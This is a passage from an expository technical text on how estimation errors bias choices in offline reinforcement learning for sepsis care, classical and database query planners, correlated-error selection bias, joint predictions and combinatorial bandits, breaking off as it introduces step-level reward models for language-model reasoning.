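*Offline reinforcement learning* uses a fixed set of past records to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Tang and colleagues proved that their additive estimates, or *factored action values*, are exact if each treatment affects a separate aspect of the patient's condition, the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each aspect, and the policy chooses each treatment based only on the aspect it affects. Medicines for chronic heart failure roughly fit this description, because each class works by a different mechanism.

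In the sepsis simulator, the additive method had an advantage with scarce data because it reduced noise. This advantage was larger when good treatment was rare in the records. When the records never contained the best action, valuing each combination separately did relatively poorly even with many episodes, while the additive method could still estimate the missing combination from its parts.

Tang and colleagues also used intensive-care records from 19,287 patients with sepsis. Every four hours, the program chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors. An additive model has only nine free parameters for these 25 combinations. The learned policy's estimated score was 91.6, compared with 90.3 for the clinicians, on a scale where 100 means that every patient survives for 48 hours. The standard error was 2.1 and the estimate was based on an effective sample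 of about 178 patients, so this is not good evidence that the policy would save more lives than the clinicians did.

The program that valued each combination separately almost never recommended more than 500 millilitres of fluid, although guidelines call for large volumes in critically ill patients. The additive program recommended these larger volumes more often, as the clinicians had. Tang and colleagues suspect that the patients who received high doses were too few and too varied for the first program to learn from. Lee and colleagues later reported that their own method of splitting action values into parts also learned from less data than existing methods on a sepsis treatment problem.

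One safeguard is to forbid combinations that never occur in the records. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) does this for ventilator settings, which leaves 1,870 combinations, and then values each combination as the sum of its parts' values. The program can't choose a dangerous combination that is absent from the records, but it can still overvalue a harmful one that clinicians have used.

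Landers, Killian and colleagues (2024) built a test for *BraVE* in which interactions between moves are severe. An agent crosses a grid with several dimensions and can make any set of moves at once. Moving up or left may be safe on its own, while doing both together lands the agent in a pit. The programs learned from recorded journeys in which a tenth of the moves were optimal and the rest random. The table gives average returns in an eight-dimensional grid with 65,536 possible combinations of moves, where higher is better. BraVE values combinations as a whole but examines only a few of them at each step. The last column shows a general-purpose method with no special treatment of combinations.

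| Share of interior positions with pits | Additive values | BraVE | General-purpose method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −24.4 | −8.2 | −27.0 |
| 5% | −78.4 | −19.0 | −85.8 |
| 10% | −140.4 | −16.9 | −88.1 |
| 50% | −902.6 | −54.8 | −106.4 |
| 100% | −1,131.4 | −41.6 | −112.4 |

Even a few pits could make the additive model fail. With five pits among 625 positions, the additive model averaged −480, while BraVE averaged −5.6. The gap nearly closed only when the five pits were spread among 15,625 positions.

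Landers and colleagues trace the failure to how the additive model learns. When it values "up and left", it adds two values, one based on where "up" alone would lead and the other on where "left" alone would lead, although the agent will end up in neither place. The sum is too high, and the program uses it to estimate the value of earlier moves, so the error grows with each round of learning. The experiment shows how bad the problem can get, but the grid was designed to have strong interactions, so it provides little evidence of how often such interactions occur in practice.

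Interactions cause fewer problems in standard simulations of walking and grasping. *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (2024) found that additive methods generally performed well on its benchmarks, though it lists unmodelled interactions as a limitation. *Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy that chooses each joint's movement independently with one that models how the movements fit together. This comparison tests the same assumption of independence, but in how a program chooses actions rather than how it values them.

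| Source of the records | Independent choices | Interactions modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Expert controllers | 778.1 | 778.7 |
| Partly trained controllers | 341.8 | 345.2 |
| Mixture of both | 724.7 | 753.2 |
| Mixture that also includes random actions | 388.3 | 499.2 |

With expert data, modelling interactions between joints barely helped, perhaps because the recorded movements were already well coordinated and copying each joint's movements separately was enough. When the data included random actions, modelling interactions raised the average return by 29%. Good results on expert data are therefore weak evidence that interactions can be ignored when the data are messier.

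One compromise is to choose the parts in sequence, so that each choice takes the earlier ones into account. In *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, Flavin and Sen (2026) compared 220 configurations of learning programs that could practise in simulators. Choosing in sequence gave the best performance overall, but additive value models gave the best balance between performance and the amount of computation. In the offline comparison by Landers and colleagues, however, choosing in sequence did slightly worse than choosing independently, with an average return of 554.5 against 558.2.

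*REValueD* (2024) shows that splitting a value into parts that are added together lowers the average overestimate in the targets that a program learns from, but makes those targets vary more. Its remedy, training several value models and combining their estimates, reduces the variation without changing the average overestimate.

### Planners that ignore harmful effects

Programs that plan deliveries or assembly work often deliberately ignore that one action can undo what another requires. They describe each action by what it requires, which facts it makes true and which it makes false. To estimate how far a situation is from the goal, they solve a simpler problem in which actions never make anything false. A lorry that drives from one town to another then counts as being in both, and it never runs out of fuel. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) traces the idea to work from 1996 and 1997.

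In the simplified problem, no action can undo the result of another, so a plan for two goals can be a plan for one followed by a plan for the other, as *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) explains. The shortest solution of the simplified problem is never longer than the shortest real plan, so its length is an optimistic estimate of the real plan's length. Finding that shortest solution is too slow in practice, according to *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023), so planners use approximations. One approximation is the sum of separate costs described earlier, which can count shared steps twice.

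These estimates work well partly because they only guide the search. The planner still tracks the full effects of every action it considers and stops only when it has reached the goal, so a wrong estimate can waste time but cannot make the planner accept a plan whose steps undo one another. The main danger is an unrecognised dead end, where the goal is out of reach but the simpler problem still has a solution. For example, a lorry may have two trips left to make, fuel for only one and nowhere to refuel. In the simpler problem the first trip uses no fuel, so the second still looks possible.

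*Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) examines 30 common benchmark types of planning problem, assuming that the planner knows the exact length of the shortest solution to a simplified version of each problem. Twenty-four of the 30 types have no unrecognised dead ends. In 17 of those 24, a search that gets stuck where every neighbouring situation looks worse can always escape within a fixed number of steps, however large the problem. In 12 of those 17, the search method used by the planner FF would find a plan in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

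The approach was also successful in practice. Of the 13 planners in the 2004 competition that did not have to find the shortest plan, 12 used estimates of this kind. Hoffmann proves that FF's approximate estimate recognises the same dead ends (situations from which no plan reaches the goal) as the ideal one. In his experiments, it also kept most of the ideal estimate's other good properties in many kinds of problem. Six of the 30 kinds have unrecognised dead ends, and the estimate can lead a search into them.

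## Database query planners as a measured example

Database query planners depend more on estimates than delivery planners do. Every plan a query planner considers returns the correct answer, but some take thousands of times longer than others, and the planner usually chooses between them using estimates alone.

A *query* describes the data a user wants, such as the ratings of all films made by German companies, but not how to find it. If the database keeps films, companies and ratings in separate tables, it has to *join* them by matching the rows that belong together. It usually joins two tables at a time and feeds each result into the next join. Starting with the German companies keeps these intermediate results small, whereas starting with every film and its rating produces a huge table, most of which the database later throws away. The database can join nine tables in 9! = 362,880 orders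 even if it adds them one at a time, and it can choose among several methods for each join.

The query planner searches these plans and estimates how many rows each join will produce. A formula turns the row counts into a cost for each step, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest total cost. A lower cost means a higher value, so underestimating a plan's cost inflates its value.

### Treating conditions as independent

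The *selectivity* of a condition is the share of rows that satisfy it. Planners commonly keep separate statistics for each column of a table and combine conditions by multiplying their selectivities:

estimated rows = total rows × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_k

Multiplying together the fractions of rows that meet each condition is correct if the conditions are statistically independent. Suppose a table lists a million cars, of which 10% are Hondas and 2% are Accords. For a query for Honda Accords, the planner estimates 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2,000 rows. But every Accord is a Honda, so the true number is 20,000. If the query also specifies a factory that built 4% of the cars, including all the Accords, the estimate falls to 80 while the true number stays at 20,000.

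All three selectivities in this example are exact, so better statistics on each column would not help. Taking logarithms turns the product of the selectivities into a sum, which has no interaction term for the correlation between make and model.

Assuming independence can also make an estimate too high. If 1% of the cars are Mustangs, which Ford makes, the planner estimates 1,000 rows for Honda Mustangs, but there are none. Leis, Radke and colleagues argue in *Query Optimization Through the Looking Glass, and What We Found* that underestimates are more common because people usually ask about things that exist.

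A planner can detect correlations within one table by testing the query's conditions on a sample of, say, 1,000 rows. Correlations between tables are harder to detect. For example, actors born in Paris are more likely to appear in French films, but the birthplace and the film's country are in different tables. None of the five database systems that Leis and colleagues tested could detect such correlations.

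### The Join Order Benchmark

Earlier benchmarks mostly used artificial data, generated under the same assumptions planners make, that values are independent and evenly spread. Estimates therefore looked much better than they would on real data. Leis and colleagues used the Internet Movie Database, with 21 tables of films, people and companies, and wrote 113 queries that a film enthusiast might ask. Each query in this *Join Order Benchmark* has 3 to 16 joins.

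They collected over 100,000 size estimates from PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, and four other systems, and compared them with the true sizes. The typical estimate was almost exactly right for conditions on a single table, but the errors grew quickly for joins. The table shows how often an estimate was wrong by a factor of ten or more.

| Joins | PostgreSQL | Most accurate of the five systems |
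|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 25% |
| 3 | 52% | 36% |

Most of the large errors were underestimates. One commercial system frequently predicted a single row for queries with more than two joins.

To measure how much these errors slowed queries, Leis and colleagues modified PostgreSQL so they could replace its size estimates with the true sizes. The cost formula and the rest of the system stayed the same, so differences in running time came from the size estimates. With PostgreSQL's own estimates, about 40% of the queries ran roughly as fast as with the true sizes, or faster. About 36% took at least twice as long, and 11% took at least ten times as long.

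The cost formula mattered much less than the size estimates. When the planner had true sizes and the data fitted in memory, a very simple formula that mainly counted rows produced plans that ran 34% faster than those from PostgreSQL's own formula, which takes up more than 4,000 lines of code. Guy Lohman, who worked on query planning at IBM for many years, put errors from the cost model at no more than 30%, and errors in estimated sizes at many orders of magnitude. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the benchmark, quotes his assessment.

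### A negligible gain and a large risk

Most of the queries that did not finish in a reasonable time used a *nested-loop join*, which compares every row of one table with every row of the other. The usual alternative, a *hash join*, puts the rows of one table into a lookup table, then goes through the other table once.

Leis and colleagues point out that if PostgreSQL estimates a cost of 1,000,000 for the nested loop and 1,000,001 for the hash join, it will choose the nested loop. This could happen when the planner estimates that one side of the join has one row and the other has a million. The nested loop would then need 1 × 1,000,000 comparisons, and the hash join would read 1 + 1,000,000 rows. If the first side really has 1,000 rows, the nested loop needs a billion comparisons, while the hash join reads only 1,001,000 rows. Choosing the nested loop therefore risks a roughly thousandfold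 slowdown for a predicted saving of one part in a million.

When Leis and colleagues disabled nested-loop joins, except those that use an index to find matching rows, every query finished and none became slower. Some were still more than ten times slower than with true sizes, mostly because PostgreSQL set the size of the lookup table in a hash join from its estimate. An underestimate made the table too small and slow to search. Leis and colleagues then patched PostgreSQL to let the table grow as rows arrived. Although the estimates were as bad as before, fewer than 4% of the queries now took more than twice as long as with true sizes.

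They recommend avoiding options that offer a small gain at the risk of a large loss, and leaving a decision until the query runs if the true sizes will be known by then. Which options are risky depends on circumstances such as where the data is stored. An *index* lets a database find matching rows without reading the whole table. In PostgreSQL, a join that uses an index was at worst five times slower than a hash join when all the data was in memory. The same kind of join could be disastrous with data on a magnetic disk, where jumping between locations is slow.

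A safer plan can have a much higher estimated cost than the one it replaces. *PARQO* (2024) describes a planner that searches for plans with a low expected penalty over the likely estimation errors. For one query in the Join Order Benchmark, its plan had an estimated cost of 12,500, compared with 4,600 for PostgreSQL's plan. A rival method considered only plans within 120% of the lowest estimated cost, so it never examined the safer one. In simulations, PARQO's plans were much less likely to incur large penalties. But the simulated errors came from the same error model PARQO used to choose its plans, so this test could not show whether that model was accurate.

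### How underestimates attract the search

Two queries in the benchmark differ only in whether they ask for films by American or German companies. PostgreSQL chose the same plan for both. That plan's true cost was 1.35 times that of the best plan for the American query and about three times for the German one.

There are few German companies, so the best plan for the German query starts with them. PostgreSQL estimated their number almost perfectly, but it favoured many intermediate results involving several tables because its inaccurate estimates for them were even lower. It estimated 1,047 rows for one result that had about 303,000. *Is it Bigger than a Breadbox* (2025) gives a more extreme example from the same film data, in which underestimated intermediate results led PostgreSQL to a plan that took 3,400 seconds. After a correction for the bias, the planner found one that took 141 seconds.

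Correcting only some of the estimates can make the choice worse. Suppose plan A has an estimated cost of 1,000 and a true cost of 10,000, while plan B has an estimated cost of 2,000 and a true cost of 50,000. The planner runs A, records its true cost and next time switches to B, which is five times slower. Engineers at IBM ran into this problem when they built a planner that learned from past queries. According to the 2025 retrospective, they called it "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance". Leis and colleagues suspect that similar problems affect many newer planners based on machine learning.

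### More search and more options

In the Join Order Benchmark, fuller search usually found better plans, even though the estimates were bad and it had more chances to exploit their errors. Leis and colleagues gave several search methods the same PostgreSQL estimates and then recalculated the cost of each chosen plan with the true sizes. These are the results for a database with many indexes, where 1 is the cost of the best possible plan.

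| Search method | Median cost | 95th percentile | Worst query |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensible join orders | 1.42 | 15.3 | 35.3 |
| Greedy, taking the cheapest next join | 2.04 | 20.3 | 136 |
| Best-looking of 1,000 random plans | 2.10 | 77.6 | 3,303 |

A fuller search can help because the plans' true costs differ so much. For most queries, a typical random plan cost orders of magnitude more than the best one, so even poor estimates were useful for ruling out bad plans. The advantage was smaller when the database had few indexes. In that case, a greedy method that always chose the step with the smallest estimated result had a slightly lower median cost than the full search (1.01 against 1.03), and its worst plan was also better.

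Estimation errors did more harm when more columns were indexed. With indexes only on the columns that identify each row, average plan cost was 13% higher with PostgreSQL's estimates than with true sizes. After Leis and colleagues also indexed all the columns that refer to other tables, it was 2.2 times as high as with true sizes. The extra indexes still made most queries faster because they made a few excellent plans possible, but bad estimates made these hard to identify. When the data were on disk, 24% of the queries ran more than ten times slower than with true sizes.

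*Analyzing Query Optimizer Performance in the Presence and Absence of Cardinality Estimates* (Datta, Tsan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in a newer version of PostgreSQL. Without indexes, a simple rule that used no size estimates did nearly as well as planning with true sizes. With indexes, inaccurate estimates could lead to poor join methods even when the join order was the best possible.

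### Why smaller errors may not give better plans

Some estimation errors partly cancel each other out. PostgreSQL estimates join sizes using the number of distinct values in each column, and it often underestimated that number in large tables. When Leis and colleagues supplied the correct numbers, PostgreSQL underestimated join sizes even more. The low counts had been raising the join estimates, which partly offset the error from assuming independence.

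An error can also be too small to change the choice. Suppose two plans share some steps, and their remaining steps produce 100 rows in one plan and 400 in the other. If estimates can be off by a factor of two, both totals could be estimated at 200 rows. Smaller errors cannot reverse the choice. In general, the limit is the square root of the ratio between the two totals. *When Does q-error Predict Plan Regret?* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) shows that a measure based on this limit predicts which queries will get bad plans, but only while errors are small.

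When errors are large, the differences between the plans' true costs matter more. For each of 123 queries about an online forum, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru calculated how bad the chosen plan would be on average if the size estimates were almost pure noise. This average had a rank correlation of 0.54 with how bad the plans chosen using four learned estimators actually were (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). The size of the estimators' errors had a correlation of only 0.05. When PostgreSQL ran the plans and running time replaced calculated cost, the correlations were 0.42 and −0.16. A planner can therefore have very bad estimates for a query and lose little when the available plans are all about equally fast.

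A few extreme estimation errors can cause most of the harm. Stoian, Camacho-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Cardinality Lower Bounds*, studied Microsoft's Fabric Data Warehouse, which uses size estimates to decide how much processing power each stage of a query gets. The most extreme 0.05% of underestimates caused 95% of the total shortfall in processing power.

Their remedy is to calculate the smallest possible size of a join and raise any lower estimate to that minimum. Suppose three values occur once, once and twice in one table, and once, twice and three times in the other. A planner may not know which counts belong to the same value. The join is smallest when large counts in one table are paired with small counts in the other, which gives 1×3 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 7 rows, so any estimate below 7 must be wrong. On a benchmark of forum queries, such minimums corrected 23.6% of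 Fabric's underestimates and made some queries up to 20.1 times faster.

### Newer benchmarks and learned estimators

Planners do not underestimate on every benchmark. Leis and colleagues report in their 2025 retrospective that estimates tend to be too high on SQLStorm, a newer benchmark with queries written by a language model. They acknowledge that how they wrote the film queries may have influenced their earlier finding. Stoian and colleagues ran simpler queries on a forum dataset that SQLStorm also uses and found overwhelming underestimation in three current systems, so the kind of query seems to matter more than the data. Even if most costs are overestimated, a search for the lowest estimate still favours plans that are overestimated less than their rivals.

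Good results on the original benchmark also don't guarantee good results on harder queries. *JOB-COMPLEX* (Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues, 2025) adapted 30 of the film queries to match tables on text, such as names, and on columns that don't identify rows uniquely. PostgreSQL 16's plans took 1.99 times as long as the best known plans on the original benchmark and 11.13 times as long on the new one. A learned cost model called Zero-Shot did slightly worse than PostgreSQL on the original queries (2.39 times) and slightly better on the new ones (9.68 times).

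Learned estimators can capture correlations that multiplication misses, but the retrospective reports that few companies have adopted them. These estimators take a lot of computation to train and run, adapt poorly when data change, and can fail unpredictably. Users rarely notice when a query gets faster but quickly complain when one gets slower, so a higher average speed may not justify a new method. Some database systems instead check a chosen plan on samples or replan while the query runs.

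More accurate predictions do not necessarily lead to better choices. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) compared seven learned cost models with PostgreSQL's formula. All seven had a smaller median error on the film database, but none led to better join orders for a simplified set of film queries. The plans chosen with PostgreSQL's formula took 510 seconds in total, while those chosen with the learned models took up to 832 seconds.

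Heinrich and colleagues attribute this partly to large errors on a minority of plans and partly to the training data. The models learned mostly from plans that a traditional planner had already selected as good, but during a search they also had to evaluate bad ones. Time limits made this worse, because the researchers collecting the data stopped and left out queries whose nested-loop joins ran too long. The nested loops that remained in the data were mostly ones that had worked well.

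## Errors shared between parts and between rival options

The formula k·σ·a(m) assumes that all errors are independent. Real errors often have a common cause, such as an outdated price list or a reviewer who likes everything. The effect of such an error on a plan depends on which estimates share it. If a guidebook overrates all restaurants, the error raises the estimated value of every lunch option and mostly cancels when the planner compares them. If the guidebook overrates everything a certain tour company offers, and the plan uses that company morning, noon and afternoon, the plan's total includes the error three times.

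Correlation measures how closely two errors vary together. A correlation of 0 means they have no linear relation, and 1 means perfect agreement for errors of equal size. Below, r is the correlation between the errors of rival options, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of parts in the same plan.

### Rival options

Suppose m options have the same true value, their errors are normal with standard deviation σ, and every two errors have correlation r. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared piece and a separate piece:

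error of option i = σ(√r · c + √(1−r) · uᵢ)

Here c and all the uᵢ are independent standard normal draws. Since c is the same for every option, it has no influence on which one wins, and it averages zero. Only the separate pieces inflate the winner's estimate:

inflation = √(1−r) · σ · a(m)

A correlation of 0.75 between rival options' errors halves the inflation, so the best-looking of ten options is overvalued by 0.77σ instead of 1.54σ. Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, prove this for studies that measure thousands of genes and follow up those with the largest apparent effects.

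When the options' true values differ, errors with standard deviation σ and correlation r between options provably produce the same bias as independent errors with standard deviation √(1−r)·σ. For three options whose true values are σ apart, raising r from 0 to 0.75 halves that equivalent standard deviation, so the gap between options is twice as large relative to it. According to Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, the overestimate then falls from 0.54σ to about 0.1σ, and the chance of picking the best option rises from 73% to 92%.

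A correction for the optimizer's curse that ignores this correlation subtracts too much. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) simulated an investor who picks the asset with the highest Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. As the correlation between the assets' returns approached 1, the uncorrected estimate became unbiased and all the corrected estimates became too low.

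The shared part of the error makes the forecast uncertain, even though it doesn't affect the choice. When r = 1, the planner always picks the best option, but its estimate of that option's value can be as far off as any single estimate.

Testing rival options on the same cases is one way to make them share errors. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compares eight configurations of one language model on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winning score was on average 3.1 points above the best configuration's true accuracy. When each answered eight questions of its own, also 64 in total, the gap was 18.9 points. The winner's true accuracy was 0.4 points below the best configuration's with shared questions and 2.5 points below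 it with separate ones.

Cancellation explains only part of this difference, because a score from eight questions also has 2.8 times the standard deviation of a score from 64. In six of the nine comparisons with this budget, sharing questions made the choice worse, widening the gap between the winner and the best by less than 0.4 points compared with using separate questions.

The √(1−r) rule also requires normal errors. Viakhirev and colleagues prove that with ten options, errors that are exactly uncorrelated can inflate the winner's estimated value by up to 2.85σ, almost twice the 1.54σ for independent normal errors. In the worst case, one option chosen at random is heavily overvalued each time and the other nine are slightly undervalued, so the search always picks the overvalued one. This pattern alone would make the errors negatively correlated, but a small random error shared by all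 ten options brings the correlations back to zero.

### The same error in every part

An evaluator that overvalues every part by 0.5 points overvalues every ten-part plan by 5 points. This doesn't affect a choice between ten-part plans. But the evaluator overvalues a 20-part plan by 10 points, so longer plans gain an advantage when the planner can choose the length.

An error shared between parts can do harm even if it is zero on average. Suppose a planner can add up to 100 optional parts, each truly worth −0.5, and the evaluator misjudges all of them by the same amount, either +1 or −1 with equal chance. If the error is −1, the planner adds nothing. If it is +1, every part looks worth +0.5, so the planner adds all 100. That plan has an estimated value of +50 but a true value of −50, so the average loss across the two cases is 25.

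### Choosing among ready-made plans

When the parts of one plan share errors, those errors cancel less within its total. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every pair, counted twice. With k parts there are k(k−1)/2 pairs, so

variance of the total error = kσ² + k(k−1)ρσ²

standard deviation = σ√(k(1 + (k−1)ρ))

Suppose 100 contractors each give a client a complete building plan with ten stages. A contractor who is too optimistic about the foundations is probably also too optimistic about the roof, but one contractor's optimism has no effect on another's estimates. If all the plans are equally good and the errors are normal, the inflation is a(100), or 2.51, times the standard deviation of a plan's total error.

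| Correlation between parts | Standard deviation of a plan's error | Inflation, best of 100 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16σ | 7.9σ |
| 0.3 | 6.08σ | 15.3σ |
| 1 | 10σ | 25.1σ |

A correlation of 0.3 between the errors in any two stages is weak, but across ten stages it nearly doubles the inflation. In a plan with 100 parts, a correlation of 0.03 is enough to double it.

The contractors' errors might also be correlated, for example if they all use the same out-of-date timber prices. That would reduce the inflation, because the client is comparing rivals and a shared error gives little advantage to any one of them. *Competitive Bidding with Dependent Value Estimates* (Winkler and Brooks, 1980) studies this kind of dependence in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the item.

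### Filling every slot freely

If the planner fills each slot separately, the average inflation is k·σ·a(m) even when errors are correlated between slots, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are correlated. This assumes that the errors of rival options within each slot are still independent.

A ready-made plan with independent errors usually contains some negative ones, and correlation makes this less common. By contrast, a planner who fills slots freely has already avoided most of the negative errors, so correlation doesn't raise the average error.

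Sharing errors between slots widens the spread of the plan's total error. The largest of ten independent, normally distributed errors has a standard deviation of 0.59σ. With ten independent slots, the plan's total error averages 15.4σ with a standard deviation of 1.9σ. If every slot instead offers the same ten options with the same errors, the planner picks the same option ten times. The total error still averages 15.4σ, but its standard deviation is 5.9σ. The chance of a total error above 20σ rises from about 1% to 21%, and the chance of one below 10σ rises from about 0.1% to 18%.

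An evaluator that misjudges one style of action has a similar effect. Suppose a holiday has ten slots, each with an outdoor and an indoor option, all truly worth 5. The evaluator values indoor options correctly but misjudges outdoor ones by +2 or −2 with equal chance. If each outdoor option has its own error, about five of them look better than they are, and the planner picks those. The total is 10 points too high on average, and only one holiday in 1,024 is valued correctly. If all outdoor options share one error, half of all holidays are valued correctly, and the other half are entirely outdoors and valued 20 points too high.

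In both versions, the traveller is disappointed but no worse off, because the options were equally good. Reusing a misjudged part can also lower the true value of the chosen plan. Suppose a builder chooses a sealant for each of ten windows. The usual sealant is worth 5 points per window. New sealants are really worth 2, but the supplier's test has a one in ten chance of rating a new product at 8.

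- If the builder considers a different new sealant for each window, 65% of houses get at least one bad window. The average loss is 3 points per house.
- If the builder considers the same new sealant for all ten windows, 90% of houses lose nothing and 10% lose 30 points. The average loss is again 3 points.

Reuse makes failures rarer but larger. This is worse if a house can cope with one leaking window but not ten, but better if a single failure ruins the whole plan, because the chance of any failure falls from 65% to 10%.

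### Why separate error bars are not enough

If each of a plan's ten parts has an error with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the total error can be anything from 0, when the errors always cancel, to 10σ, when they are identical. The error bars for the separate parts are the same in all these cases. To know how uncertain the plan is, a planner needs a *joint prediction*, which gives probabilities for combinations of outcomes, rather than *marginal predictions*, which each cover only one outcome.

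*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other always lands the same way, but nobody knows which. Each has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, and the expected number of heads in ten tosses is five for both. For the fair coin, that number has a standard deviation of 1.6, while the other coin gives either none or ten. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss the second coin first, because one toss shows whether to keep using it.

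Marginal predictions are enough to calculate a given plan's expected value if that value is a plain sum, but they can fail if it isn't. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a service recommends two films to a customer, and the goal is for the customer to enjoy at least one. The customer belongs to one of two equally likely types.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
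|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A enjoys it | 100% | 0% | 73% | 50% |
| Type B enjoys it | 0% | 100% | 50% | 73% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 62% | 62% |

Films 3 and 4 have the highest averages, but about 13% of customers would enjoy neither. Almost every customer would enjoy at least one of films 1 and 2, even though their averages are lower. Multiplying the marginal probabilities, as if enjoying one film were unrelated to enjoying the other, gives only a 75% chance that a customer would enjoy film 1 or film 2.

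Ordinary neural networks have this problem because they predict each outcome separately, and a program must multiply these marginal predictions to get a joint one. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves that a network can have small marginal errors and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing. Wen and colleagues show that small errors in the joint prediction do guarantee good decisions. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most √(2d), where d is the average error of the joint prediction, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). If d is 0.02, for example, the expected loss is at most 0.2.

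*The Neural Testbed* measured the errors of seven training methods' marginal and joint predictions on simulated classification problems. The marginal errors were nearly the same, from 0.122 to 0.130, but the errors on ten predictions made jointly ranged from 0.947 to 1.375. Osband and colleagues then used six of the methods to choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions, leaving out the seventh because it needed too much computation. Methods with better joint predictions lost much less reward over 50,000 rounds, while the quality of marginal predictions had no significant relation to the losses.

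A small addition to a model can improve its joint predictions. *Epistemic Neural Networks* adds a small network, called an epinet, to an image classifier. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the epinet hardly changed the marginal predictions but made the joint predictions better than those of 100 separately trained classifiers combined. The classifier and epinet together were smaller than two of those classifiers.

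Wen and colleagues discuss an earlier paper that found joint scores add little to marginal ones in practice. This may depend on which cases the test combines. Osband and colleagues note that when inputs have many dimensions, a test may need a very large number of randomly chosen inputs to reveal a difference, so they used a special sampling method for their ImageNet test. A plan search does not choose parts at random, and it may well combine parts that have the same weakness.

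### Learning which plan is best by trying

In a *combinatorial bandit*, a program repeatedly chooses k of d items, such as the roads on a route, and receives the sum of their rewards. Researchers call the items *arms*, after the levers of slot machines. In a *semi-bandit*, the version described here, the program also sees the reward of each chosen item. Its *regret* is the total expected reward it loses by not choosing the best set every time.

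Rewards can be independent or correlated. A storm, for example, slows down all the roads in one valley. If the program always tries those roads on the same days, its estimates for them will share errors. Degenne and Perchet (2016), in *Combinatorial semi-bandit with known covariance*, prove that on some problems, every reliable algorithm's regret after a large number of rounds T is at least about

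(1 + (k−1)γ) · 2σ²(d−k)/Δ · log T

where γ is the correlation between roads on the same route, σ measures the noise in one road's reward, and Δ is the gap between the best route and the others. The factor 1 + (k−1)γ is the one from the variance of a plan's total error. The proof uses d/k routes with no roads in common, where roads on the same route share noise but different routes do not. The routes are thus like the contractors' plans. A noisier total takes more trips to tell apart from another, and the number of trips grows with the variance. For routes with ten roads, a correlation of 0.3 raises the minimum regret 3.7 times, and a correlation of 1 raises it tenfold.

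Earlier algorithms were designed either for independent rewards or for the worst case. Degenne and Perchet's algorithm adapts to the correlations, but it needs a limit on them in advance. In their simulation with five separate routes, the algorithm's regret rose roughly linearly with γ, as the formula predicts.

In *Towards Efficient and Optimal Covariance-Adaptive Algorithms for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2024), Zhou, Gaillard and colleagues estimate the covariances from the rewards instead of requiring them in advance. When rewards are independent, their algorithm's regret bound is lower than a standard worst-case algorithm's by a factor of at least √k. The bound leaves out negative covariances, although these could make learning faster. The algorithm also has to examine every allowed plan in each round, which is impractical when there are billions. For such cases, Zhou and colleagues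 offer a faster algorithm that tracks each item's variance but not the covariances between items. *Oracle-Efficient Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2025) instead saves computation by searching for the best plan only rarely, and one version of its method also uses covariances.

Correlation can also affect how much a program explores. In *Thompson sampling*, the program draws a plausible value for each item from its current uncertainty, then chooses the items with the highest draws. Kakaria, Kataria and Kotawala (2026), in *Structure, Not Belief*, correlated these draws using groups of similar items suggested by a language model. The correlated items compete for places in the chosen set, so the shared part of their draws cancels when they are compared. Kakaria and colleagues prove that if all items are equally uncertain and every pair has the same correlation r, this has exactly the same effect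 as multiplying the noise in independent draws by √(1−r). At their setting of r = 0.7, 55% of the noise remains.

Their method had 19% less regret than ordinary Thompson sampling over 2,500 rounds of artificial problems, and 41% less over 10,000 rounds of choosing among 200 news articles. But on the artificial problems, knowing which items were alike made almost no difference. In a follow-up experiment, grouping items at random reduced regret by 13.8%, and grouping them by quality reduced it by 13.9%. Keeping the draws independent and multiplying their noise by 0.6 reduced it by 27.1%, though this advantage had shrunk to about 1% by 25,000 rounds. The follow-up used only artificial problems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on news articles came from grouping and how much from exploring less.

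## Step-by-step scoring of language-model reasoning

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing steps that end in an answer. The solution is a plan and the steps are its parts, although here each part depends on the ones before it. A *process reward model* is trained to score the latest step, given the problem and the solution so far. An *outcome reward model* gives the finished solution a single score.

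Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish two meanings of a step score. Some process reward models estimate whether a step is correct, and others estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from it. The difference comes from the training data. People can mark each step as right or wrong, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to have a language model finish the solution several times from that step and check the answers.

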